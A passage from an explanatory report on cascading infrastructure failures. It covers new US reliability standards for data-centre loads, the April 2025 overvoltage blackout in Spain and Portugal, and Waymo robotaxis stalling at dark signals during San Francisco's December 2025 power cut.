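At the time of these events, NERC's standards applied to companies that run the grid and large power stations, but not to data centres. In its first warning, in September 2025, NERC recommended better practices to grid companies. Their replies showed that they generally had no adequate way to manage the risks from computing loads.

On 4 May 2026 NERC issued a stronger alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026). It was only the third NERC had ever issued at this level, according to Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026). The alert set out seven actions for grid companies, such as collecting the settings of data centres' backup supplies, studying which faults could make many sites disconnect from the grid,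 and installing recorders that capture what each site does during a disturbance. The companies should also, if possible, test new sites by raising and lowering the voltage by 10% while the computers are running.

Grid companies had to report by 3 August on what they were doing, but NERC could not penalise them for failing to take the actions in the alert. The alert also placed no direct obligations on data centres.

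On 16 July, six days before the largest loss, the federal energy regulator FERC ordered NERC to file the first binding standards by the end of 2026. The commissioners wrote in *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) that the problem needed more certainty than voluntary timelines could give. The drafts that NERC (2026) published for comment in August cover modelling data, communication with operators, coordination of protective settings and monitoring of disturbances. In October the standards passed their final industry ballot, Walton (2026) reported in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*. They would apply to computing sites of 50 MW or more connected at 100 kilovolts or above. NERC and PJM submitted separate proposals to FERC in November, Patel (2026) reported in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability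 Requirements*.

This first set does not require data centres to stay connected through a voltage dip. PJM expects NERC to add minimum ride-through requirements in 2027. Until then, the limits depend on the region and the local power company.

PJM's own proposal, set out in September in *PJM LCL Ride-through Requirements* (Egan and Choi, 2026), would let data centres cut their demand during a deep voltage dip, but they would have to return to at least 90% of their previous demand within two seconds after the voltage recovered. A site that followed this rule could use its batteries during a dip like those of 2024, but could not stay off the grid for hours afterwards. Dominion addresses repeated dips directly by requiring large computing loads to show that they can ride through at least six reclosing attempts of 50 to 70 milliseconds each, which would cover a sequence like the one in 2024.

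Savalia writes that some existing data centres cannot ride through such disturbances with their present equipment, and that some of the changes would take years. Texas exempts data centres that were operating by 14 November 2025 and some that were still being planned. PJM's *Draft of Ride Through Tariff and Manual Revisions for Large Computational Loads* (2026) puts sites that began arranging their connection before 1 November 2026 into a separate category. The data centres that left the grid in July 2026 may therefore face weaker requirements than new ones, unless their owners modify them substantially.

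If uniform limits led every company to set its equipment to stay connected only as long as the rules required, a slightly worse disturbance would still make all the sites disconnect together. In its alert, NERC asks grid companies to work with data centres so that sites ride through as much of a disturbance as their equipment can withstand. Since equipment differs, this would also spread out the points at which sites disconnect.

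## The blackout of Spain and Portugal in April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the power grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed, leaving more than 50 million people without electricity. As in Virginia, high voltage made equipment disconnect, and each disconnection raised the voltage further. In Spain, however, it was mainly power stations that disconnected, and the process continued until the whole grid had lost power.

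In the half hour before the collapse, operators at Red Eléctrica, the company that runs Spain's high-voltage grid, calmed two oscillations, in which power surged back and forth across the network, but the steps they took also raised the voltage. When it began to rise quickly, they had less than a minute and a half to respond, and one of their main tools for lowering it had to be switched by hand. No AI was involved. People made the control-room decisions, and the equipment that disconnected followed fixed rules.

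ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts from grid companies and regulators to investigate the blackout. The panel published its findings in March 2026. Its briefing, ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), describes the event as Europe's worst blackout in over 20 years and the first caused by overvoltage.

### Reactive power

The main lines of the Spanish grid run at about 400 kilovolts (kV). Excessive voltage can break down insulation, so generators and transformers have protective devices that disconnect them when the voltage gets too high. Operators control voltage mostly through reactive power. On an alternating-current grid, some energy moves back and forth many times a second between generators and equipment that briefly stores it in electric or magnetic fields, without doing useful work. Reactive power measures this exchange, in megavars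 (Mvar). Engineers count it separately from active power, which runs lamps and motors and is measured in megawatts.

By convention, capacitors produce reactive power, which raises the voltage around them. Coils and most motors absorb it, which lowers the voltage. The power engineer Janusz Bialek, in *Iberian blackout*, explains that a transmission line does both. Its electric field produces a nearly constant amount, while its magnetic field absorbs an amount that grows with the square of the current. For a 400 kV line about 100 kilometres long, plausible figures are

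net reactive power (Mvar) = 60 − 30 × (flow in MW ÷ 400)²

This line absorbs about 128 Mvar more reactive power than it produces when it carries 1,000 MW, but produces about 53 Mvar more than it absorbs when it carries 200 MW. Lightly loaded lines therefore push the voltage up, and anything that reduces the flow on many lines at once raises the voltage across a wide area.

Power stations can counteract rising voltage by absorbing reactive power. In voltage-control mode, a plant measures the voltage and absorbs more reactive power when it rises, a feedback loop like the heated tank's. Spanish rules required nuclear, coal, gas and large hydroelectric plants to do this. Wind and solar plants instead had to keep a fixed power factor, which means a constant ratio of reactive to active power.

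Power factor is active power divided by √(P² + Q²), where P is active and Q reactive power. At a power factor of 0.98, this gives

Q = P × √(1/0.98² − 1) ≈ 0.2 × P

A solar plant producing 100 MW then absorbs about 20 Mvar. If its owner cuts the output to 50 MW because electricity prices have fallen, the plant absorbs only about 10 Mvar. This raises the voltage, although nobody intended it. The lines from the plant also carry less power, which raises the voltage a little more.

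EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) calls the Spanish rule unusual and says almost all grids with a lot of renewable generation abandoned it ten to twenty years ago. EPRI is an American non-profit research institute. Two Spanish power companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for the review, and both have a stake in the dispute over blame.

### Before the oscillations

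Voltage has to be controlled locally, because a plant in the north can do little about the voltage in the south. According to the Government of Spain's *Non-confidential version of the report of the committee for the analysis* (2025), Red Eléctrica had scheduled ten nuclear and gas units to control the voltage on 28 April, two of them in the south-west. One of the two broke down the evening before, and Red Eléctrica scheduled a substitute for a few hours of the night and early morning, but not for the middle of the day. EPRI found that the number of large plants controlling the voltage was the lowest so far that year.

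There had been warning signs in the week before the blackout. On 22 April the voltage in the south-west rose by about 20 kV in under two minutes, to more than 435 kV, and some large customers disconnected. Two days later it fell just as fast. On the morning of the 28th, the voltage in some places recovered by about 30 kV within five minutes shortly after 11:00, and two transformers that supplied the railways tripped.

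Spain's voltage limits also left little room for error. Most European grids keep their 400 kV lines below 420 kV, but Spain allowed up to 435 kV. Spanish generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age, according to the summary of the panel's report in Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. The highest voltage that operators could regard as acceptable was therefore at most 5 kV below the level at which power stations were allowed to disconnect.

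### Curing the oscillations

At 12:03 the voltage, frequency and power flows across Spain and Portugal began to swing about once every 1.6 seconds (0.63 Hz). The swings lasted almost five minutes, and in the worst places the voltage moved up and down by about 30 kV. At 12:19 a slower oscillation started, at about one swing every five seconds, with Spanish and Portuguese generators swinging against those in eastern Europe like weights joined by a long spring. Engineers had known about this pattern for years, and after a similar episode in 2016 the Spanish and French operators had agreed on a procedure for it.

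They applied it both times. Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025) lists the steps:

- Operators reconnected 400 kV lines to tie the grid together more tightly. This spread the same power over more lines, so each carried less.
- They cut exports to France by a total of 1,300 MW and exports to Portugal by 545 MW. The lines running north from the sunny south became more lightly loaded.
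- They switched the direct-current link to France to a constant 1,000 MW, so that it would no longer respond to the swings.

Generation also had to fall to match the lower exports. The cheapest offers in the market came mainly from solar plants in the south, so those plants made most of the cuts. Because they ran at a fixed power factor, they absorbed less reactive power as they produced less. The first two steps therefore raised the voltage in several ways at once.

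During the oscillations, the voltage dropped as low as 375 kV in places, so operators switched off shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power whenever they are connected to the grid. EPRI counts 17 reactors switched off within ten minutes. This was a sensible response, but a quarter of an hour later the grid needed those reactors to limit high voltage.

The panel considers the damping measures successful because the oscillations stopped. EPRI is less sure, and argues that the operators were treating symptoms, since oscillations had kept coming back all morning. The damping ratio measures how fast an oscillation dies away. At 20%, each swing is less than a third the size of the last; at 5% it is about three quarters, and at 1% about 94%. Red Eléctrica says damping of the slow oscillation fell from 20% to 5% when the first disturbance began, while EPRI estimates it was 1% or less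 during the episodes.

Red Eléctrica traced the first oscillation to faulty controls at one solar plant in the province of Badajoz, and says that it ended when the plant stabilised. The panel also attributes it to power electronics in one part of southern Spain. If so, reconnecting lines and cutting exports may have done little to end it, although they still raised the voltage. Red Eléctrica maintains that these measures were necessary, and the drop in damping had made the slow oscillation more likely. Operators in the control room could not easily tell the two kinds of oscillation apart because, as EPRI notes, one forced by a single plant can look like the grid's natural swing if the frequencies are close.

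### From 12:22 to 12:33

The voltage began to recover at 12:22. The operators started to reconnect shunt reactors and asked for another gas-fired plant in the south to help control the voltage. The plant they chose needed an hour and a half to start and would have been ready at 14:00. At 12:30 every voltage was still within the Spanish limits, but voltages were rising. By 12:32 about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected.

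The voltage then began to rise steadily. Large wind and solar plants cut their output by about 500 MW within a minute. At a power factor of 0.98, that would have removed about 100 Mvar of reactive power absorption. Smaller wind and solar plants lost another 208 MW for unknown reasons. Demand on the local networks also seemed to rise by 317 MW, partly because rooftop solar panels, which grid operators could not see or control, were switching off automatically. Data from two manufacturers show that their inverters tripped as the voltage rose, which was another common-mode response.

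The times in the table come from the panel and from *Six months after the Iberian blackout*, Modern Power Systems' summary of the panel's earlier factual report.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to rise steadily |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz trip, disconnecting 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces begin to trip, disconnecting 928 MW |
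| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to lose step with the rest of Europe; load shedding begins |
| 12:33:20 | The link to Morocco trips |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France trip |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France trips and the grid collapses |

The first large trip happened while the main grid was at 418 kV, well within the limit. The high voltage was on the 220 kV side of the transformer near Granada, which connected the 400 kV grid to a network that collected power from wind and solar plants. Such transformers adjust their ratio in steps, called taps, but typically wait 10 to 60 seconds before the first step. Red Eléctrica infers that the taps were still set for the low voltages of a few minutes earlier. A transformer set to give 220 kV when the main grid is at 375 kV would give about 245 kV, the top of the normal range, when the main grid reaches 418 kV.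 EPRI also thinks the speed of the voltage rise was the most likely cause.

Before the trip, the plants behind this transformer had been absorbing 165 Mvar. Without them, the voltage on the main grid nearby rose to 424 kV. Nineteen seconds later the plants near Badajoz disconnected, the voltage rose above 435 kV, and other plants disconnected within a second. Red Eléctrica could identify only 834 MW of lost generation in this last group, but the fall in frequency suggests the true loss was more than 1,100 MW. Many small plants keep no record of when or why they disconnect.

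### Load shedding made the voltage worse

Spain was now short of power, and the flow of electricity from France rose to about 3,800 MW just before 12:33:20. If alternating-current lines carry too much power, the generators at the two ends slip out of step, which engineers call a loss of synchronism. Protective devices then disconnect the lines to keep the disturbance from spreading.

The direct-current link made the shortage worse. Operators had set it to a constant 1,000 MW to help with the oscillations, and its controls did not respond to low frequency. It therefore kept exporting 1,000 MW to France until the last moment, while Spain's grid was collapsing.

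When a shortage of power pulls a grid's frequency below set levels, automatic load shedding disconnects customers in stages. Spain's scheme first disconnected about 2,000 MW of pumps at hydroelectric stations, at 49.5 Hz, and then industrial and other customers. According to the panel, the Spanish and Portuguese schemes worked exactly as designed. But disconnecting customers reduces the load on the lines and removes equipment that absorbs reactive power, and both raise the voltage. The shedding helped the frequency, but the higher voltage tripped more generators and the frequency fell again.

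The designers had prepared for a shortage of generation in which voltage was not the main problem. This time high voltage caused the shortage, and the remedy raised the voltage further. The panel's simulations show that more heavy rotating machinery, which slows a fall in frequency, would not have prevented the blackout, because Spain's grid would still have lost synchronism with France's. Some commentators had blamed a lack of such machinery.

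### Seconds for a job that took minutes

The operators had 27 seconds between the first large trip and the collapse. If they had reacted as soon as the voltage began its steady rise at 12:32:00, they would have had another 57 seconds. The next trip came 19 seconds after the first, and the grid lost synchronism about three seconds later. The panel concludes that the operators could not connect the remaining reactors in time, because someone had to decide on each switching operation and carry it out.

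The operators were experienced and already dealing with an emergency. In their busiest ten minutes that morning, they switched 17 reactors and five lines and changed two settings on the link to France, an average of one action every 25 seconds.

| Response | Time it needs |
|---|---|
| One manual switching action, at the morning's fastest pace | About 25 seconds |
| First step of a typical automatic tap changer | 10 to 60 seconds |
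| One run of a typical control-room program that checks the grid for risks | Every 5 to 15 minutes |
| Starting the chosen gas plant | 90 minutes |

At 25 seconds per action, the operators would have had time for two actions in the minute before the first large trip. A big reactor absorbs roughly 150 Mvar, about as much as the grid lost at Granada, so one more reactor in the right place might have made up for that loss. But the operators would have had to guess where, and after the second trip they didn't have time for even one action.

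The operators' last real chance was therefore the ten minutes after 12:22, when the voltage was rising but still within limits. They used some of that time to reconnect reactors. EPRI asks why they did not also start hydroelectric plants, which can be ready much faster than gas plants and could have damped the oscillations and controlled the voltage. Several hydroelectric plants had shut down that morning because of low prices. The published reports do not discuss this option.

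EPRI also points to the large amount of manual work. The operators made more than a hundred switching actions that affected the voltage that morning, and switched one reactor in the south six times in three hours. A program that checks the grid every few minutes falls behind when someone changes the grid every 25 seconds, so the operators may have been acting on outdated information. EPRI does not know which programs the control room had, or what they showed.

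Europe's official scale for grid incidents was not designed for events this fast. According to the panel's classification, reproduced in *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026), the voltage in Spain was more than 10% above normal for 16 seconds. This does not count as a voltage violation, because the scale requires the deviation to last more than 30 seconds.

Automatic switching is the obvious remedy, and it needs no AI. EPRI reports that France has it on about half of its reactors and capacitors. During a seven-second fault in Sweden in 2022, 35 such devices switched automatically in quick succession and helped to prevent a collapse. But a badly designed scheme could have made things worse in Spain. If the reactors had reacted instantly during the first oscillation, they might have switched on and off with every swing. Designers have to choose a delay long enough to keep the devices from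 reacting to an oscillation but short enough to let them stop a runaway, and once the scheme is running, people can supervise only its settings.

### Restoring the supply

Most power stations need electricity from outside to start. A few, mainly hydroelectric, can start without the grid by using their own batteries or diesel generators, which is called a black start. Engineers then build a small island of supply around each one, adding customers and generators in careful steps, and join the islands together. They can also bring in power from a neighbouring grid that is still running.

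Spain and Portugal used both methods to restore power. France and Morocco supplied electricity over the lines that had automatically disconnected in time to protect their grids, while black-start stations created islands elsewhere. Eight islands were running in Spain by 15:30, according to Power Peak Digest. Several attempts to create islands failed, including those in Galicia, Cantabria and Andalusia, and operators had to restore power to those areas from neighbouring ones.

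Some power stations were hard to start. Elsewhere, solar panels reconnected without coordination and upset the balance of a small island, a section of the grid running separately from the rest. Operators could not see how much these panels were producing. Telephone systems failed at some local network companies and power stations, which made it hard to agree on the next step, although the main grid operators' own phone lines kept working.

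Portugal rejoined the European grid at 18:36 by connecting to a Spanish line. Its transmission network was fully restored at 00:22, almost twelve hours after the blackout, and Spain's at about 04:00. According to the Spanish government's committee, 99.95% of demand had been restored by 07:00.

### Many causes

The panel attributed the blackout to a combination of factors rather than a single root cause: oscillations, lightly loaded lines, wind and solar plants on fixed power factor, conventional plants that absorbed too little reactive power, manually switched reactors, a narrow voltage margin, and protective devices that tripped too early. Its simulations suggest that a larger reserve of reactive power could have stopped the cascade. The blackout is closer to Perrow's idea of a normal accident than the failure at Sayano-Shushenskaya was, because no broken part started it and the measures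 taken against one problem made another worse.

The blackout was foreseeable, though. The panel thought its causes were so similar to those of a 2024 blackout in south-east Europe that it began by amending two recommendations from the investigation into the earlier one. Damián Cortinas, who chairs ENTSO-E's board, said engineers have been able to control voltage for decades, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Final blackout report by European operators confirms event was caused by multiple*.

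Most of the panel's recommendations follow from the causes. Wind and solar plants should control voltage wherever possible, and grid companies should automate their shunt reactors and monitor how much reactive power they have in reserve. Spain should keep its main lines between 380 and 420 kV. The panel also recommends checking that generators' protective settings match the rules, and investigating when a plant trips unexpectedly on an ordinary day. It wants defence plans to include a way to detect a fast rise in voltage, black-start tests every three years, and telephones that work for at least 24 hours without the public network.

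The recommendations are voluntary, but Spain has begun to make changes. Red Eléctrica now authorises renewable plants to help control the voltage. On the day of the blackout, the Spanish grid had one STATCOM, an electronic device that absorbs or produces reactive power almost instantly. Maio reports in *Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* that Red Eléctrica later put a second into service and planned two more.

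### The argument over blame

Red Eléctrica blames the generators for the blackout. According to its report, conventional plants failed to absorb the required reactive power, and several plants disconnected while the voltage was still at a level they had to withstand. In *The SO presents its report* (2025), the company defends its planning, which assumed that every plant would follow the rules.

The government's committee spread the blame more widely. *Spanish government identifies critical failures in the 28-A blackout* (Giorgi, 2025) reports that the committee found too little voltage control, planning mistakes and early disconnections, and that it pointed to Red Eléctrica.

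EPRI's review presents the power companies' side, although EPRI says it does not assign fault. EPRI listened to recordings of calls between Red Eléctrica and the network company in the south-west. In the calls, Red Eléctrica's operators said they were short of plants to control the voltage in the south, and mentioned the market's ranking of offers by price as an obstacle to getting more. The recordings do not show whether the operators believed they could ignore that ranking in an emergency.

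The rules were weak. The panel confirmed that several large conventional plants fell short of their target, but the rule required them to meet it only 75% of the time, set no response time, and carried no financial penalty. EPRI adds that Spanish plants had to be able to absorb reactive power equal to only 15% of their rated output, compared with 33% in most other systems. For a 1,000 MW plant, the difference is 180 Mvar, more than the grid lost at Granada. Red Eléctrica had proposed a stricter procedure that would have included renewable plants, but it had not been approved.

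These accounts mostly fit together. The generators did less to control voltage than Red Eléctrica expected, and Red Eléctrica began the day with unusually few of them and did not replace the one that failed in the south-west. An operator that plans on full compliance needs a way to check it, and control rooms can monitor the plants' reactive output in real time. The panel left the question of legal responsibility to the national authorities. Bialek reports that in April 2026 the Spanish regulator opened proceedings against Red Eléctrica for alleged "very serious" infringements and against power companies for alleged "serious" ones.

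Maturana and Blackburn (2026) report that the blackout raised doubts about Spain's reliance on renewable energy and its plan to close its nuclear plants, and politicians argued about both. Portugal also gets much of its power from wind and sun, but it requires those plants to control voltage, and Bialek says it had no voltage problem of its own. No Portuguese generator tripped until the Spanish cascade was well under way. This suggests the fault lay in how Spain used its renewable plants, though it does not show that a grid with so many of them is as easy to run as an older one.

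### Does interconnection spread failure or contain it?

Portugal lost power because its grid was connected to Spain's. France's grid was also connected to Spain's, but France lost about 7 MW of demand and one nuclear reactor. Network scientists have studied more generally when links between systems help or do harm, and two of their models have been especially influential.

*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2010) models two networks, such as a power grid and the communication system that controls it, in which each node depends on a partner in the other network. If a node fails, its partner fails too, and so does any node cut off from the largest connected part of its own network. Those failures cause more in the first network, and failures keep spreading between the two until no more nodes fail or none are left working.

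Suppose the nodes in a network are linked at random, with an average of k links each, and a fraction p of them survives the initial damage. A single network keeps a large connected part as long as p is greater than 1/k, but two interdependent networks need p to be greater than about 2.46/k. With an average of four links per node, a single network holds together until only 25% of its nodes survive, while the pair collapses when fewer than about 61% survive.

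The pair of networks also fails more abruptly. If slightly more than 61% of the nodes survive the initial damage, about 31% still work after the cascade, but if slightly less than 61% survive, practically none do. A single network with the same initial damage would still have 54% of its nodes connected. An operator would therefore see little warning before the pair collapsed.

The Spanish grid failed abruptly through a voltage cascade within one electrical network. Communications kept working during the cascade, so the model's mechanism did not cause the collapse. The model fits the restoration better, because power stations needed telephones to coordinate and the telephones needed electricity. The main grid operators avoided this problem because their telephone systems had their own power, which breaks the model's assumption that a node fails as soon as its partner does.

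Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (2012), in *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks*, found that links between networks can also help, with an intermediate number making large cascades least likely. In their model, each node can hold a limited load. When it has too much, it passes the load to its neighbours, which may overload them in turn. Adding a few links between two separate networks made the largest cascades less likely because each network could pass some of its load to the other. Too many links made large cascades more likely again, because each network received more of the other's cascades and the added links let the whole system carry more load, so there was more to spill.

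Spain's links to other grids both helped and caused problems. France sent up to 3,800 MW when Spain ran short, and after the collapse France and Morocco helped to restart the grid. But the slow oscillation exists only because Spain belongs to a grid that reaches eastern Europe, and cutting exports to control the oscillation helped to raise the voltage.

Neither model includes voltage. In Brummitt's, nodes fail because they carry too much load, whereas Spain's lines carried too little. Neither model includes protective devices that cut a link on purpose, either, and these explain why Portugal collapsed and France did not. The lines to France opened within about two seconds of the loss of synchronism, but nothing separated Portugal from Spain before both collapsed. Portugal might not have survived alone, since it would have instantly lost about 2,000 MW of Spanish imports, but its load shedding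 was at least designed for that kind of problem.

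## Vehicles and trains that stopped in power cuts and needed people to restart them

After a power cut, some machines stay stopped long after the supply recovers because a person has to restart them. In Britain on 9 August 2019, the grid's frequency returned to normal within five minutes, but 22 commuter trains could not move until a technician reached each one. In San Francisco on 20 December 2025, driverless taxis stopped at dark traffic signals and waited for remote staff to confirm that they could go. The trains and cars stopped as their software specified, but too many stopped at once for the available staff to restart them quickly.

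The San Francisco case is one of the few here that involved AI, because AI software drives Waymo's taxis. The trains followed fixed rules.

### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 customers, nearly a third of the city's total. The outage began at 13:09 and peaked two hours later, according to Smart Cities Dive (2025). Traffic signals went dark, and police officers had to direct traffic.

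Between noon and 23:00, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area, according to the company's filing with the California Public Utilities Commission (Waymo, 2026). The cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes the software also asks a remote assistant to confirm that the car may cross. The assistant advises but does not steer, and the car waits for an answer. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution during its early deployment, the company explains in *Autonomously navigating the real world*.

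Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But at about 17:00, requests rose far above their usual level, answers slowed, and some cars waited at intersections. It was also around sunset, and darkness may have made the intersections harder to judge, although Waymo has not given that as a reason. Waymo had been returning cars to their depot since about 15:00 because of power cuts at its own facilities. At 17:55 it suspended the service and stepped up its efforts to park or recall cars. It resumed most of the service the next day.

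The filing lists 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car needed outside help to proceed. In more than 96% of them, the car then drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the other cars. Waymo points out that the count includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary traffic jams. According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority, Waymo's representatives declined to say at a city hearing in March 2026 how long the cars had blocked traffic.

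City staff found 42 separate reports of trouble with driverless cars between 14:00 and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday, according to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Seven involved Waymo cars blocking public transport, delaying one vehicle by 41 minutes. A stopped car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. The city thinks these records miss many incidents because its staff had more urgent work, but it says it cannot fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout.

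The two accounts differ on when the trouble began. Waymo says its cars had no notable difficulty in the first hours. But at 14:20, firefighters arriving at the burning substation had to move a Waymo car that was in their way. From about 15:00, emergency dispatchers were calling the company's hotline. They made 31 calls and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line in total, mostly on hold. One person stayed on for 53 minutes. Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive the locations of blocked streets, sending five messages in three hours, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages*.

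### How a queue for approval grows

A simple model shows how quickly such a backlog can form. Suppose 20 people answer requests and each answer takes 30 seconds, so they can handle 40 a minute. On a normal day, 25 requests a minute arrive from cars with unrelated problems. Somebody is free to answer about 96% of requests immediately, and the average wait is a fraction of a second. More than 40 requests arrive in a minute only about once in eight hours, and the staff quickly catch up. A manager who saw these figures might well conclude that the company employs too many people.

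Now a blackout raises the rate to 75 a minute. The backlog grows by 35 a minute, and after ten minutes 350 requests are waiting. A new request has to wait for all of them, which takes 350 ÷ 40 = 8.75 minutes. In general, if λ requests arrive each minute, the staff can answer μ, and λ is larger than μ, the wait after t minutes is

wait = (λ − μ) × t ÷ μ

| Requests per minute | Wait for a new request |
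|---|---|
| 25 | About 0.1 seconds on average |
| 38 | About 23 seconds on average |
| 75 | Almost 9 minutes after ten minutes, and still growing |

Waiting times are a poor early sign that the staff are near their limit. At 38 requests a minute, the staff are busy 95% of the time, but the average wait is still under half a minute.

The backlog also outlasts the surge that caused it. If requests fell back to 25 a minute after those ten minutes, the backlog would shrink by only 15 a minute, and the staff would need another 23 minutes to clear it.

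In a small fleet the backlog would eventually level off, because a car that is already waiting does not send another request. If 500 moving cars send 75 requests a minute, each car drives for an average of 6 minutes and 40 seconds before it needs help. Overloaded staff release 40 cars a minute, so each car gets an answer every 12.5 minutes on average and stands still for 5 minutes and 50 seconds of that time. About 230 of the 500 cars would be standing in the street at any moment.

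Stopped cars can also block each other, as the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noticed in pictures from San Francisco (*On Waymo's Traffic Jams*). Clearing such a jam may mean releasing the cars in a particular order. This is difficult if the company handles each car's request for help separately, because a car stuck behind another one can't move even after it gets an answer.

Waymo's published figures are not enough to reconstruct the queue. If the 7,000 crossings were spread evenly between 13:00 and 18:00, there would have been about 23 a minute, and Waymo says only some of them led to a request. The company later reported having about 70 remote assistants on duty, who could handle 140 requests a minute if each took 30 seconds. For a queue to form, the requests must therefore have come in a short burst, taken much longer than 30 seconds each, or waited behind requests from other cities.

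### Mobile networks and the missing time limit

At first, outside experts suspected that the cars had lost contact with the remote staff. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the blackout had knocked out mobile networks as well as traffic signals. In its filing, Waymo blamed the number of requests and did not mention lost connections. The high share of cars that eventually drove on by themselves fits that explanation but does not rule out local network failures.

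In a February 2026 letter to Senator Edward Markey, Waymo wrote that a car that loses contact with remote assistance can keep driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over. If that was already true in December, a car with no connection would have left the intersection, while a car that was connected but got no answer stayed there. The cars apparently had no fallback for when remote staff were too busy to answer.

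A time limit would close this gap. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, told Markey that its trucks are designed to make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if for any reason nobody answers. This is harder in a city because there may be nowhere nearby to pull over, and reaching a free space may mean crossing the intersection that led the car to request help.

Stopping makes sense for one car that cannot tell whether an intersection is clear, because a stationary car is less likely to hit anyone. But stopped cars can endanger people elsewhere, such as a patient waiting for an ambulance, and the danger grows with the number of cars that stop. Engineers use the term "minimal risk condition" for the state a driverless car should reach when it cannot continue. Smith has argued for years that the term needs a minimum standard, and that a car that pauses in a traffic lane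 where a human driver would not should arguably count as less automated than its makers say.

A larger disaster could increase requests and reduce answers at the same time. If the mobile network had failed across the city, more remote staff would not have helped.

### Should Waymo have stopped sooner?

Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless-car safety and emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that he saw an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure. In his view, Waymo could not cope with so many cars needing help at once, and should have suspended the service as soon as the cars started having trouble. He also asked what would happen if thousands of robotaxis blocked the roads after an earthquake.

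At the March hearing, Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident response, said the company had not immediately cancelled trips and paused the service because its protocol was to get riders safely to their destinations. The Voice of San Francisco reports that the power company's estimates of when power would return were also too optimistic. Cooper called Waymo's delay in communicating with the city "unacceptable".

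This answers only part of the criticism, since Waymo could have refused new rides while its cars finished the trips they had started. But suspending the service would not have cleared the streets immediately, because cars on their way to a depot or parking space still had to cross dark intersections, and each crossing could produce another request. The city received most of its reports between 18:00 and 20:00, after the suspension. An earlier suspension would probably have helped most by getting cars off the road in daylight, before the queue formed.

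There had been an earlier warning on 8 June 2025, when the city had also activated its emergency centre. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline five times and spent 38 minutes on the line without an effective response, and the mayor had to send a text then too.

### What Waymo disclosed and what it changed

Waymo at first refused to give the regulator the number of stops, calling it confidential, but published it three weeks later. It was more open about its staffing. According to the letter to Markey, about 70 remote assistants are on duty worldwide at any time for more than 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43. About half of them work in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. Each request goes to any free assistant with the right training, so no assistant watches a fixed group of cars. Waymo says that an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, and that the cars resolve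 most of their questions themselves before the answer arrives.

That average mostly reflects ordinary days, when cars in different places need help for different reasons. In a blackout, the important figure is how many requests the cars could send at once. Outsiders cannot calculate that figure because all seven companies that Markey questioned refused to disclose how often their remote staff step in, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

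At the hearing, the city supervisor Bilal Mahmood objected to relying on staff in the Philippines during an emergency. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, replied that the staff's location had played no part in the December failure. The figures support this, because the extra delay in reaching overseas staff is negligible for a car that has to wait several minutes. A message typically takes 0.25 seconds to travel between a car and the overseas staff, and 0.15 seconds between a car and staff in the United States.

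KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Jain also said Waymo can bring in more remote staff when demand rises, but Cooper did not say how many it had added. In the model above, the company would have to go from 20 people to 38 within minutes to keep up with 75 requests a minute. Halving the time per answer to 15 seconds would also be enough, but a person with so little time may simply approve whatever the car proposes.

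Waymo's main change was to reduce the number of requests. Staff can now mark a region as blacked out, and they get an alert when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. In a regional outage the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", Jain said in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). A person now makes one decision for the whole area instead of one for each car at each intersection. This removes the bottleneck, but it also removes a check that Waymo once thought necessary, and a mistaken instruction could now affect every car in the region.

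The change deals with dark traffic signals but not with other events that can stop many cars at once. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco over the Fourth of July holiday in 2026. On 18 November, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reported that the company had paused its service there again because cars could not get through flooded streets. It is unclear whether overloaded remote staff contributed to either episode. *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* (Hogan) explains that Waymo also issued a recall that month, carried out as a software update, partly because its cars had trouble at intersections where people direct traffic, as happens at many intersections during a blackout.

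A California law gave driverless car companies until 1 July 2026 to provide a phone line on which emergency crews can reach a person within 30 seconds. But San Francisco's deputy fire chief said that remote staff sometimes cannot get a car moved, and that firefighters then have to move it themselves.

### Britain, 9 August 2019

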